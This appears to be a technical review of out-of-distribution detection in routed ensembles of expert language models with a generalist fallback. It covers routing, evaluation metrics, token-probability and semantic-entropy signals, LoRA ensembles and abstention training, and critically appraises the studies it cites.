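# Out-of-Distribution Detection in Ensembles of Expert Language Models, and Routing to a Generalist Fallback

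## Experts, routers and fallback models: how the system works and what counts as unfamiliar

Some AI systems answer questions with a collection of language models instead of a single one. Most of these models are experts, each fine-tuned on one domain or task. A router decides which model receives each query, and it sends queries that no expert should answer to a general-purpose model, the generalist fallback. This works only if the system can detect unfamiliar queries. Machine-learning researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means distinguishing inputs that resemble a model's training data from inputs that don't.

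Developers make an expert by fine-tuning a base model, a network already trained to predict text on a very large and mixed corpus. Fine-tuning continues that training on a much smaller set, such as legal questions with their answers, until the model's output shifts towards it. The model keeps much of what it learned before. A law expert, for example, was trained on many recipes during pretraining but none during fine-tuning. So "out-of-distribution" here means unlike the fine-tuning data, even if the base model met similar text in pretraining. Developers have many models to build with; *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 182,000 in the public library of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

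Take a system with an expert for law, one for medicine, one for mathematics, and a generalist. Three queries come in:

- "Is a contract binding if only one side has signed it?"
- "My client is suing a hospital that gave him 10 mg of methotrexate every day. Was that dose too high?"
- "Ako sa robia bryndzové halušky?", which asks in Slovak how to make potato dumplings with sheep's cheese.

The contract question is easy to route. The router turns the text into a list of numbers (an embedding) or feeds it to a small classifier, then computes a score for each expert. The law expert scores well above the others, so the router passes it the query. The law expert answers, and no other model runs.

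The dose question goes through the same steps but is more likely to get a bad answer. The words "client" and "suing" raise the law score, so the law expert may well receive what is really a pharmacology question. It will then produce a fluent paragraph in legal language, possibly with a wrong number in it. The medicine expert would be a better choice, although the courtroom phrasing is unlike its training data, and the generalist might be better still.

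The dumpling recipe falls outside all three experts' fields. A router that can only output "law", "medicine" or "mathematics" cannot indicate this, so it will send the recipe to whichever expert scores highest, even if every score is low.

### Two other things called ensembles and experts

"Ensemble" more often means a set of models whose outputs someone combines. Chen and colleagues sort the methods by when the combining happens. During generation, a system can average the models' probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word),

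$$p(t)=\sum_m w_m\,p_m(t),$$

where $p_m(t)$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to token $t$ and $w_m$ is that model's weight. This takes extra work when the models cut text into different tokens. After generation, a system can collect several complete answers and pick or fuse them. Routing comes before generation: one model gets the query and the others stay idle. (Merging, which blends the models' parameters into one permanent network, is a separate technique again.) Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, a review of 2,289 studies, draw the same line and leave out ensembles that run every model. The difference matters for OOD detection. When every model runs, their disagreement is a warning that comes at no extra cost. A routed system has one answer and nothing to compare it with.

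The second confusion is with mixture-of-experts models, in which the "experts" are sub-networks inside a single language model. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the standard layer as

$$g_i(x)=\frac{\exp(h_i(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(h_j(x))},\qquad y=\sum_{i\in\mathcal T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

Here $x$ is the network's internal representation of one token, $h_i(x)$ is the raw score for sub-network $E_i$, $N$ is the number of sub-networks, and $\mathcal T$ is the set of the few sub-networks with the highest scores. The router chooses again for every token at every such layer, so a single sentence passes through many sub-networks. The formula cannot indicate that no sub-network suits the input, because the weights $g_i$ always sum to one and at least one sub-network is always selected.

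These sub-networks also don't line up with subjects like law or medicine. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 internal features that best predict when a given sub-network fires and sorted features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If a sub-network were devoted to one domain, its 20 features would all fall in a single cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. The average was 11.3 clusters in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE-1B-7B, which shows some coherence but far from a specialty. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) also finds that sub-networks specialize in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX code, rather than broad domains, and *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites earlier work in which routing tracked human subject areas only weakly. A mixture-of-experts model can still serve as the generalist or as one of the experts,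 but its internal router doesn't do the job described here.

### The case for specialists

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, argues for such systems under the name "expert orchestration". Six of its ten authors list an affiliation with Martian, a model-routing company. In the proposed design, models called "judges" rate other models on qualities a user cares about, such as factual accuracy or legality. Routers then use those ratings to pick a model for each query from an approved set of specialists and generalists.

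One argument for specialist models is that they are easier to maintain. A specialist has a narrow input space, so testing it takes less work and the right answers are easier to establish. Repairing it leaves the other models unchanged, whereas fixing a large general model in one domain can cause regressions in another. Another argument is that specialists save money, since a frontier model is a wasteful way to do basic arithmetic. The third argument is political: if a router can find the best model for a query, a small developer can win users with one excellent narrow model, without matching a large laboratory in every domain.

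The paper relies on results from existing routers as evidence of performance. CARROT, which predicts each model's cost and quality from the prompt, beat every single model across a range of costs on the benchmark RouterBench. FrugalGPT, which tries models one after another until an answer scores well enough, kept similar quality at a fraction of the cost. These results measure how well routers choose from a pool of models on benchmark questions. As the paper reports them, they provide little evidence about queries that suit none of the specialists.

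The paper also acknowledges the objection that general models with tools are already "good enough" for most uses. Its response is that specialists consistently do better in high-stakes or knowledge-heavy domains, but it cites no evidence there. Work from the following year is much less one-sided.

*Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the case for specialist models. Further training on German medical text raised the win rate of 7-billion-parameter models against a 24-billion-parameter general model about 3.5-fold, but it also caused some language mixing and wordiness. In *MedMeta* (2026), a test of drawing conclusions from medical studies, the specialist MedGemma beat its general counterpart Gemma when neither had the source material, but the difference was no longer significant when both had it. Specialists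 do worse against the largest models. On the counselling leaderboard of *PsychePass* (2026), general models such as GPT-5.2 lead every counselling-specific model by a wide margin, although the specialists are competitive on empathy.

The most public dispute is over whether general-purpose models outperform commercial clinical assistants, as *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reported. The later journal version compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. A reviewer of the first submission saw "fundamental flaws" in the design and the inferences (*Peer Review File*, 2026), and *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the study as contested.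 Commercial clinical assistants also need not contain a fine-tuned expert model.

On this evidence, a specialist can perform much better than its size would suggest, which is a good reason to use one where cost or privacy rules out a frontier model. The claim that specialists beat the best generalists on quality looks much weaker. In a routed system, a strong generalist weakens the case for having experts, but it also makes a good fallback for inputs they can't handle.

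Quirke and colleagues list several open research questions, including how to scale routing to many models, how to place new models with little performance data, and how to weigh several judges, but they do not list OOD detection. A router that picks "the most appropriate" model from a set always selects one, even if none is suitable, so another mechanism has to check whether the selected expert is suitable.

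### Where a foreign query can be caught

The system can first fall back before any expert runs, when the router uses the query's text and whatever it stores about the models to send the query straight to the generalist. This is fast and takes little compute. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) calls it pre-generation routing, and Mai and colleagues found that 63% of the query-routing studies in their review inspect the query's text or embedding. But the text may be misleading. The dose question is full of legal words, and a router that matches on vocabulary has no information about how well the law expert would handle methotrexate. The Slovak recipe should be easy to identify as unfamiliar at this stage.

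The second opportunity to redirect a query comes after the expert has processed it but before the expert writes anything. Processing produces activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers, and a small classifier called a probe can be trained on them. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a probe to estimate $\hat p(x)$, the probability that the smaller of two models will answer query $x$ correctly. If $\hat p(x)$ is at least a cutoff $\tau$, the smaller model answers. Otherwise the query goes to a stronger, more expensive model, which is called deferral. In one test the smaller model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics specialist, and the stronger one was the general-purpose GPT-OSS-20B. At $\tau=0.6$ the pair matched the larger model's 91.2% accuracy at 17% lower cost. This setup is close to the architecture discussed here, but the queries were mathematics problems,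 so the probe was picking out hard questions within the expert's subject. The test doesn't show whether the probe would also flag queries outside that subject, such as a request for a recipe.

The last place is after the expert has answered, when the system can use the probabilities the expert gave to its own words or a second model's assessment of the answer. Moslem and Kelleher use the term cascade for systems that try a cheap model first and escalate when the response looks inadequate. More information is available at this stage, but the user has to wait while the expert generates a complete answer that the system may discard. For the dose question, the relevant evidence might be a low probability on the one number that matters, in a paragraph of otherwise confident legal prose.

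All of this depends on calibration, the agreement between a model's stated or computed confidence and how often it is right. If answers given with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time, a confidence cutoff will let wrong answers through. Mai and colleagues put miscalibration at 75% for query routing, the highest rate among the scales they compare. Their extraction relied partly on language models, and independent extractions agreed only moderately on some failure categories, so the exact figure deserves less weight than the ranking.

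### What "unfamiliar" can mean

So far "foreign" and "unfamiliar" have covered several ideas that come apart in practice.

In the literal sense, an input is unfamiliar if it is far from the fine-tuning data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a set $\mathcal D_{\text{ID}}$ that contains everything drawn from the same distribution as the training data. An input outside that set is OOD, whatever the model does with it. But nobody can say exactly where the set ends. In the paper's example, an image classifier labels 93.7% of its test pictures correctly. Its accuracy falls to 80.4% at twice the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times, and none of these steps is obviously the one where the pictures become OOD.

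Text has the same problem. A contract question in Slovak, put to a law expert fine-tuned on English, has a familiar subject but an unfamiliar surface. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), also about images, describes an ongoing disagreement over such cases. Some hold that a model ought to cope with any change of surface, so a detector should react only to new meaning. The paper favors rejecting inputs when surface changes make the model unreliable, but concedes that no universal boundary exists. Researchers also distinguish near OOD from far OOD. Near OOD inputs differ from the training data in meaning but share its style or domain, as the dose question does for the law expert. Far OOD inputs differ in both respects, as the dumplings example does.

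A query can also count as unfamiliar because it falls outside the scope the operator intended. A law firm may want its system to refuse medical questions even if the model would answer them correctly. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) built 21 assistants, each restricted to one job by a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation), and gave them exam questions plainly outside that job. In English, Llama-3.1 (8B) accepted 99.5% of the legitimate queries but refused only 25.5% of the off-topic ones. The corresponding figures for Qwen-3 (235B) were 99.1% and 99.3%. Mistral (24B) refused nearly all the off-topic queries but also more than a quarter of the legitimate ones. These were general models with no fine-tuning for the job, so the results show only that instructions to stay on topic are unreliable in some models.

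*Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (2025) also tests scope. In its benchmark, GQR-Bench, a router must accept queries from law, finance and health datasets and reject queries from seven other datasets, which must not be used to train it.

What a user cares about is usually competence: will this model get this question right? Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope in this sense as

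$$\mathcal D_f=\{x\in\mathcal X \mid f(x)=\Omega(x)\},$$

the set of inputs $x$ on which the model's output $f(x)$ equals the true answer $\Omega(x)$. ("Scope" is their word; it has nothing to do with the operator's wishes.) Unlike $\mathcal D_{\text{ID}}$, this set changes when the model changes. The definition suits classifiers, where an answer is right or wrong. A page of legal advice can be right in parts, so for language models someone first has to decide what counts as correct.

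The sets $\mathcal D_{\text{ID}}$ and $\mathcal D_f$ overlap but are not identical, and each mismatch causes a different kind of error. For example, a question about which gas plants absorb from the air is unlike anything in a law expert's fine-tuning data, but the expert will very likely answer it correctly because it retains the base model's knowledge. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 (12B) on German law, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, barely changed, from 71.6 to 71.0. A detector that flags the plant question is right that it differs from the fine-tuning data, but it diverts a query that the expert could have handled.

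The opposite case, in which the expert gets a familiar question wrong, is more dangerous. For example, the medicine expert may misinterpret "SOB" in an admission note, where it stands for "shortness of breath", even though the term is very close to its training data. No measure of distance from the training data will catch this kind of error, because the distance is small. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), the medically fine-tuned UltraMedical did worse than its general-purpose counterpart on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms, though this result covers only one model family in one domain.

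Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a monitor by the errors it stops. Across 54 combinations of image dataset and network, they found that excellent OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that the detector with the best OOD score is not necessarily the best at catching mistakes. In a routed system, handing over a query helps only if the generalist would do better than the expert, so even the expert's competence is not quite the right target. Benchmarks like GQR-Bench nonetheless label a query by the dataset it came from, which is far easier than grading answers.

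### Scoring a detector on ten queries

A detector gives each query an OOD score, a number that should be higher for foreign queries. If the score is above a threshold, the system treats the query as foreign. Here are ten queries with invented scores for the law expert. In this example, the expert's fine-tuning data cover the five marked "in".

| Query | Status | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| Is a contract binding if only one side has signed it? | in | 0.10 |
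| Can a landlord keep the deposit for a worn carpet? | in | 0.15 |
| How long do I have to appeal a judgment? | in | 0.25 |
| What does a force majeure clause cover? | in | 0.30 |
| Was my client's daily methotrexate dose too high? | foreign | 0.35 |
| How much paracetamol may a ten-year-old take? | foreign | 0.55 |
| How far away is the Moon? | foreign | 0.70 |
| Who owns a whale that washes up on a beach? | in | 0.80 |
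| Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. | foreign | 0.85 |
| Ako sa robia bryndzové halušky? | foreign | 0.95 |

With the threshold at 0.50, the detector flags four of the five foreign queries. It misses the methotrexate question, which is phrased like a legal one, and wrongly flags the whale question, which is about property law but contains almost no legal words.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank queries, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random foreign query scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Five foreign and five legal queries make 25 pairs. The foreign query scores higher in 22 of them, and the other three all include the whale query, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. Random scoring would give about 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that queries in the expert's own subject tend to score higher than foreign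 ones.

FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positive class, and papers differ on which class they call positive. If the foreign queries are positive, catching at least 95% of five means catching all five, so the threshold has to drop just below 0.35. One of the five legal queries, the whale query, is then a false alarm, which gives an FPR95 of 20%. If the legal queries are positive, accepting all five pushes the threshold above 0.80, and three of the five foreign queries are accepted too, which gives 60%. The detector and the scores are the same in both calculations, so an FPR95 is close to meaningless unless the paper states the positive class. On a set this small, a single odd query also determines the result.

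When foreign queries are rare, most of the queries a detector flags can be false alarms, even if its AUROC is good. For example, if ten of 1,000 queries are foreign and a threshold catches all ten but also flags 20% of the rest, the system flags 208 queries, 198 of which are legal questions that the law expert should have kept. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, for such imbalanced cases, because precision is the share of flagged queries that are foreign.

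Evaluating a complete router requires two more measures. Specialist recall is the share of in-scope queries that reach the right expert, and general recall is the share of off-topic queries that reach the fallback. A router that sends everything to the generalist scores 100% on general recall and zero on specialist recall, so its plain average is 50%. Šléher et al. (2026), in *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, therefore report the harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$, of two accuracies $a$ and $b$ that are closely related to these recalls. The harmonic mean is zero if either accuracy is zero. They weight the accuracy on off-topic queries by the size of each dataset, so a router that handles the largest dataset well can score highly while failing on a small one.

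## Signals in the expert's own answers: token probabilities, repeated sampling and trained abstention

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so an OOD score based on the expert's own output takes the least compute to obtain. But ordinary fine-tuning gives little reason to expect the law expert's probabilities to drop whenever a question is really about pharmacology, so a simple cutoff can't be relied on to catch the methotrexate query.

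### Why a foreign query can get a confident answer

During fine-tuning, the model sees a question $x$ with a reference answer of $T$ tokens, $t_1,\dots,t_T$, and the training procedure changes its parameters to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal L=-\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P(t_i\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

The loss falls when the model puts more probability on the reference answer. Suppose the law expert's training data consist of 20,000 legal questions, each with a legal answer. The loss then doesn't measure how the model responds to questions about recipes or drug doses, and no reference answer reads "this isn't a legal question". The model learns to produce one form of answer with high probability and is never trained to withhold it.

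Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued similarly in *R-Tuning* that a model trained only on correct answers learns to guess, and their measurements mostly support this. They put three sets of unanswerable questions to models before and after ordinary fine-tuning, with a prompt that allowed refusal. After fine-tuning, OpenLLaMA-3B and LLaMA-13B refused less often on all three sets (in one case the rate fell from 24.1% to 6.0%), but LLaMA-7B refused more often. Evaluation also encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, so a developer who keeps the best-scoring version of a model will tend to keep one that guesses.

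Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, asked what such a guess looks like. They proposed that the model falls back on one fixed distribution over answers,

$$g^{*}=\arg\min_{g}\sum_{j\in U}\ell(g,a_j).$$

Here $U$ is the set of fine-tuning questions whose content the base model doesn't know, $a_j$ is the training target for question $j$, and $\ell$ is the training loss. They call this a "blind guess" because $g$ doesn't depend on the question. It is the best possible answer without reading the question.

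They tested this on Llama 2 (7B) by changing the targets of the unfamiliar examples. In one multiple-choice training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly among A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread across the four letters, and the second's moved towards B and C. On trivia questions, a model trained to answer "I don't know" on unfamiliar examples used the phrase more as questions became less familiar. When the researchers attached the same number of "I don't know" labels to random examples instead, the model's use of the phrase no longer tracked unfamiliarity.

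Reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards instead of reference answers, gave the same pattern. A correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3, so a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing was the better policy, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, whereas it increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0.

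The experiment has an important limitation for routing because Kang and colleagues drew their test questions from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data. They use "unfamiliar" to mean unknown to the base model. This covers the medicine expert asked about an obscure drug, but not the law expert asked for a dumpling recipe that its base model may know well. For queries outside the fine-tuning distribution, they say only that models tend to produce nonsense.

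### Calibration after fine-tuning

More recent work measures overconfidence directly. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, then averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins $B_m$:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

A bin with a mean confidence of 90% in which only 60% of the answers are right has a gap of 0.30.

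*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on average, but ECE rose by 13.1%, and wrapping the question in the usual chat format added another 2.74%. Narrower fine-tuning can also harm calibration. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measured stated confidence on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, before and after fine-tuning on a target task. In one setting, the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, worsened by 14.7 points. With the paper's own training method, it worsened by 9.1 points.

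*Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) tested conformal predictors on models fine-tuned on sequences of tasks, including legal and medical ones. A conformal predictor turns a model's confidence into a set of candidate answers. It keeps every answer $y$ for which $-\log p(y\mid x)$ is at or below a cutoff, which is chosen using held-out questions so that the set should contain the right answer 90% of the time. The researchers chose the cutoffs before fine-tuning, then retested the models afterward with the same cutoffs. For Llama-3 8B, coverage (the share of sets containing the right answer) fell by 27 points in the sequence that moved from general questions to law, while accuracy fell by 4. In the medical sequence, coverage fell by 22 points and accuracy by 3.

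Part of that contrast is less striking than it looks. In the paper's most detailed example, coverage on a task called MNLI fell from 0.87 to 0.34 after one unrelated round of training, while accuracy hardly moved. But accuracy had started at 0.30 on a task with three possible answers, so it had little room to fall. Each version of an expert still needs its own cutoff. On the most varied sequence, Llama-3 8B lost 33.1 points of coverage with old cutoffs, but only 1.8 when a cutoff was refitted for each task on 200 held-out questions. One shared cutoff for all tasks left a loss of 5.6 points. Refitting requires held-out questions from each task, which a developer has for a known subject such as law but not for every topic a user might raise.

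However, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* that fine-tuning Llama-3 (8B) improved the calibration of its token probabilities on three of four question sets. On MMLU, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.347 to 0.081. But the original model was already instruction-tuned and poorly calibrated, and the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. An expert can therefore be well calibrated in its own subject, where its developers will naturally check, and still be overconfident elsewhere.

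### Token probability and token entropy

The simplest signal is the probability of the expert's preferred answer,

$$\hat p=\max_{y\in\mathcal Y}p(y\mid x),$$

where $\mathcal Y$ is the set of possible answers, for instance the letters A to D. For a longer answer, a system can average the probabilities of the tokens the expert wrote. The system defers when the number is low. This costs no extra model calls, because the expert computes these probabilities anyway.

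Averaging can hide the token that matters. Suppose the law expert answers the methotrexate question in 80 tokens, assigning probability 0.98 to 79 of them and 0.30 to the dose. The average is 0.97. Taking the minimum would reveal the low probability of the dose, but it would also flag many good answers that contain one unusual name. A low probability may reflect rare wording more than an unfamiliar subject, which is one reason to compare the expert with its base model.

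Token entropy uses more of the distribution. At each position,

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_1,\dots,p_k$ are the probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens, rescaled to sum to one. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is 0 bits. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit and four give 2. The score for an answer is usually the mean over its tokens, again from a single call.

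Neither number separates uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about content. An expert might split its probability between "the tenant" and "a tenant" when the legal point is clear, or assign high probability to every token of a wrong answer. In tests by Chuang and colleagues, a system that used the fine-tuned Llama-3's token probabilities had to defer 70% to 90% of questions to match the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter model. The savings were therefore modest even though all the questions were in-distribution.

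### Sampling the expert several times

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, compares whole answers. The system asks the expert the same question $N$ times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. It then groups answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups:

$$H_{\text{semantic}}=-\sum_{c=1}^{C}q_c\log_2 q_c,$$

where $C$ is the number of groups and $q_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. The expert runs $N$ times for every query, including the easy ones, and the fallback runs once more if the system defers.

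Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gives an example with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. On a multiple-choice question whose right answer was B, the model chose D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 0.4 for D and 0.2 for each of the others, so

$$H_{\text{semantic}}=-0.4\log_2 0.4-3\times 0.2\log_2 0.2\approx 0.529+1.393=1.922\text{ bits}.$$

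The cutoff was 1.343 bits, the average for the questions the model answered correctly in a small calibration set. The system therefore sent the question to Qwen2.5-3B, which answered B. The five samples were spread as evenly as possible over the four options, so the signal was as strong as five samples can give.

The study covered seven pairs of a small model and a larger one, on five question sets. Mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of the 35 combinations, for right and wrong answers alike. Deferral on semantic entropy changed accuracy as follows, averaged over the question sets:

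| Small model | Larger model | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | +26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | +20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | +18.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | +5.0 |
| SmolLM2-360M | SmolLM2-1.7B | +3.0 |
| Gemma3-1B | Gemma3-4B | −3.0 |

SmolLM gained 26.0 points with Phi-3.5-mini as its fallback but only 3.0 with the larger SmolLM model, so the quality of the fallback matters a great deal. The signal failed with Gemma3-1B, which repeated the same wrong answers, so its semantic entropy stayed near zero and never triggered a deferral.

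These numbers are much less reliable than the table suggests. Each combination has 20 to 50 questions, and with 20, a single answer changes the score by 5 percentage points. Before any routing, the same SmolLM model scored 70% on WinoGrande (a test with two options per question) in one pairing and 40% in the other. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0% on that test, where random guessing would score about 50%. This suggests that the scoring program often failed to find a usable answer in the model's text, so some of the gains may come from larger models following the answer format better. None of the study's seven approaches is a control that defers the same share of questions at random. The SmolLM and Phi pair deferred 80% of questions on one set, and if the larger model is much better, deferring that many will raise accuracy even if they are chosen arbitrarily.

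The headline finding is also inconsistent with the sampling results. Mudgal attributes the near-zero token entropy to tokens with probabilities above 0.999, but the sampling procedure drew only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. If "D" had a probability of 99.9%, it would have been the only candidate, and all five samples would have been D. They were not, so the entropy and the samples must come from different distributions, perhaps because the prompts differed. Mudgal doesn't explain the difference, so the study is weak evidence that token entropy is useless in small models generally.

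The small models were all general-purpose, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuned experts. The law expert's answers may vary when a question is outside its field, as Qwen's did on the hard question. Or fine-tuning may narrow the answers until the expert behaves like Gemma3-1B. If the law expert answers a question about plants correctly five times, the entropy will be zero, which suits the user but not an operator who wants the expert to stay within its scope.

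Paragraphs are also harder to group than letters. For free text, Mudgal grouped answers by the words in them, with a similarity cutoff of 0.85. If two answers each have ten different words and differ only in "daily" and "weekly", their similarity is 0.9 on plain word counts, so they would be grouped together. Confusing daily and weekly doses of methotrexate can be fatal. The method also used around 640 tokens per query, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer.

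### Several copies of the expert

A model that repeats one wrong answer gives no warning, however often the system samples it. Separately trained copies might repeat different wrong answers, and then their disagreement would show. Full copies take a lot of memory, so researchers mostly work with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ of the base model and trains a small correction, the adapter:

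$$o=(W_0+BA)h.$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input, $o$ is its output, $B$ has only $r$ columns, and $A$ has only $r$ rows. If $W_0$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and $r=16$, the adapter has 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W_0$.

A developer can train $M$ adapters on the same legal data from different random starting points and average their predictions, $\bar p=\frac1M\sum_m p_m$. A common measure of disagreement is

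$$H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m),$$

the entropy of the average minus the average entropy. If one copy gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.05, each has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, but their average is an even split with 1 bit. The disagreement is 0.71 bits. This takes $M$ training runs, and $M$ passes for every query.

Bayesian versions of LoRA learn a distribution over adapters in one training run, and the system draws several adapters from it at query time. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) changes the correction to $BDA$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that switches each of the $r$ components on or off with a learned probability. The system draws ten such patterns and averages the ten predictions. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes $A$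 and $B$ themselves random. It reports an ECE 84% lower in the best case, using about 1.2 times the training resources of ordinary LoRA. *BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) found that the uncertainty from a Bayesian adapter tracked errors better than the uncertainty from a trained ensemble of LoRA models, but the task was to predict an electronic property of porous crystals.

The main gap for routing is that these headline results measure calibration or error, not whether foreign queries score higher than legal ones. The copies also share a base model and a training set, so they can make the same mistake. If the base model misreads an abbreviation and the fine-tuning data never correct it, ten adapters may all give the same wrong reading. When the answer is a paragraph instead of a choice from a list, the system also has to decide which paragraphs agree, which is the grouping problem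 again.

### Training an expert to abstain

Developers can also train the expert to mark its own doubtful answers. R-Tuning first runs the base model on every training question. It then adds "I am sure" to the reference answer where the base model was right and "I am unsure" where it was wrong, and fine-tunes on the result. At query time, the system prompts the expert to state whether it is sure and reads the probability of each reply. A variant, R-Tuning-U, sorts the questions without an answer key. It samples ten answers to each question and marks the half of the questions with the highest entropy as unsure. The repeated sampling is therefore done once, before training, instead of at every query.

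Self-REF, the method of Chuang and colleagues, adds two new tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for "confident" and one for "unconfident". The base model answers the training questions, and the developer appends the token that matches whether each answer was right. Fine-tuning then uses the model's own answers, but it blocks learning from the text of the wrong ones, so the model learns to label a mistake without learning to make it. The confidence score is

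$$c=\frac{P(\text{confident})}{P(\text{confident})+P(\text{unconfident})},$$

and the system defers if $c$ is below a threshold. With Self-REF, Llama-3 (8B) matched the 70-billion-parameter model after deferring 39% of MMLU questions, and between 40% and 65% on the other three sets. That is better than token probabilities managed on any of the four.

Better calibration doesn't explain Self-REF's advantage. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the fine-tuned model's token probabilities had a slightly lower calibration error (ECE) than Self-REF, 0.059 against 0.066, but required twice as many deferrals, 80% against 40%. A perfectly calibrated score can still be useless for choosing which queries to hand over, as when a model reports 62% confidence in every answer and is right 62% of the time.

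Later methods follow the same idea. *Abstain-R1* (2026), for example, adds reinforcement learning after the supervised stage. A recurring difficulty is getting the model to abstain the right amount. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) reports that this kind of fine-tuning can leave a model too cautious or too ready to answer. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), the variant that refused most often caught the most unanswerable questions but had the lowest precision, because it also refused more answerable ones. Excess caution does less harm in a routed system than in a lone chatbot, since the fallback still answers, but it means the expert answers few questions.

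The signals differ considerably in cost:

| Signal | Work per query | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | the expert's one answer | none |
| Semantic entropy | $N$ answers, plus grouping | none |
| LoRA ensemble | $M$ passes | $M$ runs instead of one |
| Bayesian LoRA | several passes, often ten | one modified run |
| Confidence token or phrase | one answer and a few tokens | one run on labelled answers |

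### Whether the habit carries over to new kinds of query

The confidence token needs the least compute of the trained or sampled signals. But abstention data can't cover everything users will ask, so the expert must also learn to abstain on queries unlike those in the data.

Chuang and colleagues trained Self-REF on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, and tested it on MMLU. To match the larger model, Llama-3 had to defer 70% of questions, compared with about 40% after training on MMLU. Mistral-7B had to defer 75%, compared with 70%. The paper describes this as a slight degradation, which is fair for Mistral-7B, but the share of questions Llama-3 could answer itself fell by half, from about 60% to 30%.

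R-Tuning also gives mixed results. Zhang and colleagues trained on half the subjects in a dataset and tested on the other half, scoring how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, LLaMA-13B scored 77.3 with R-Tuning against 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning, but LLaMA-7B scored 74.6 against 78.1. R-Tuning did better when trained on five datasets together, beating every baseline on an unseen sixth. Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks, but this seems too strong given the mixed single-dataset results.

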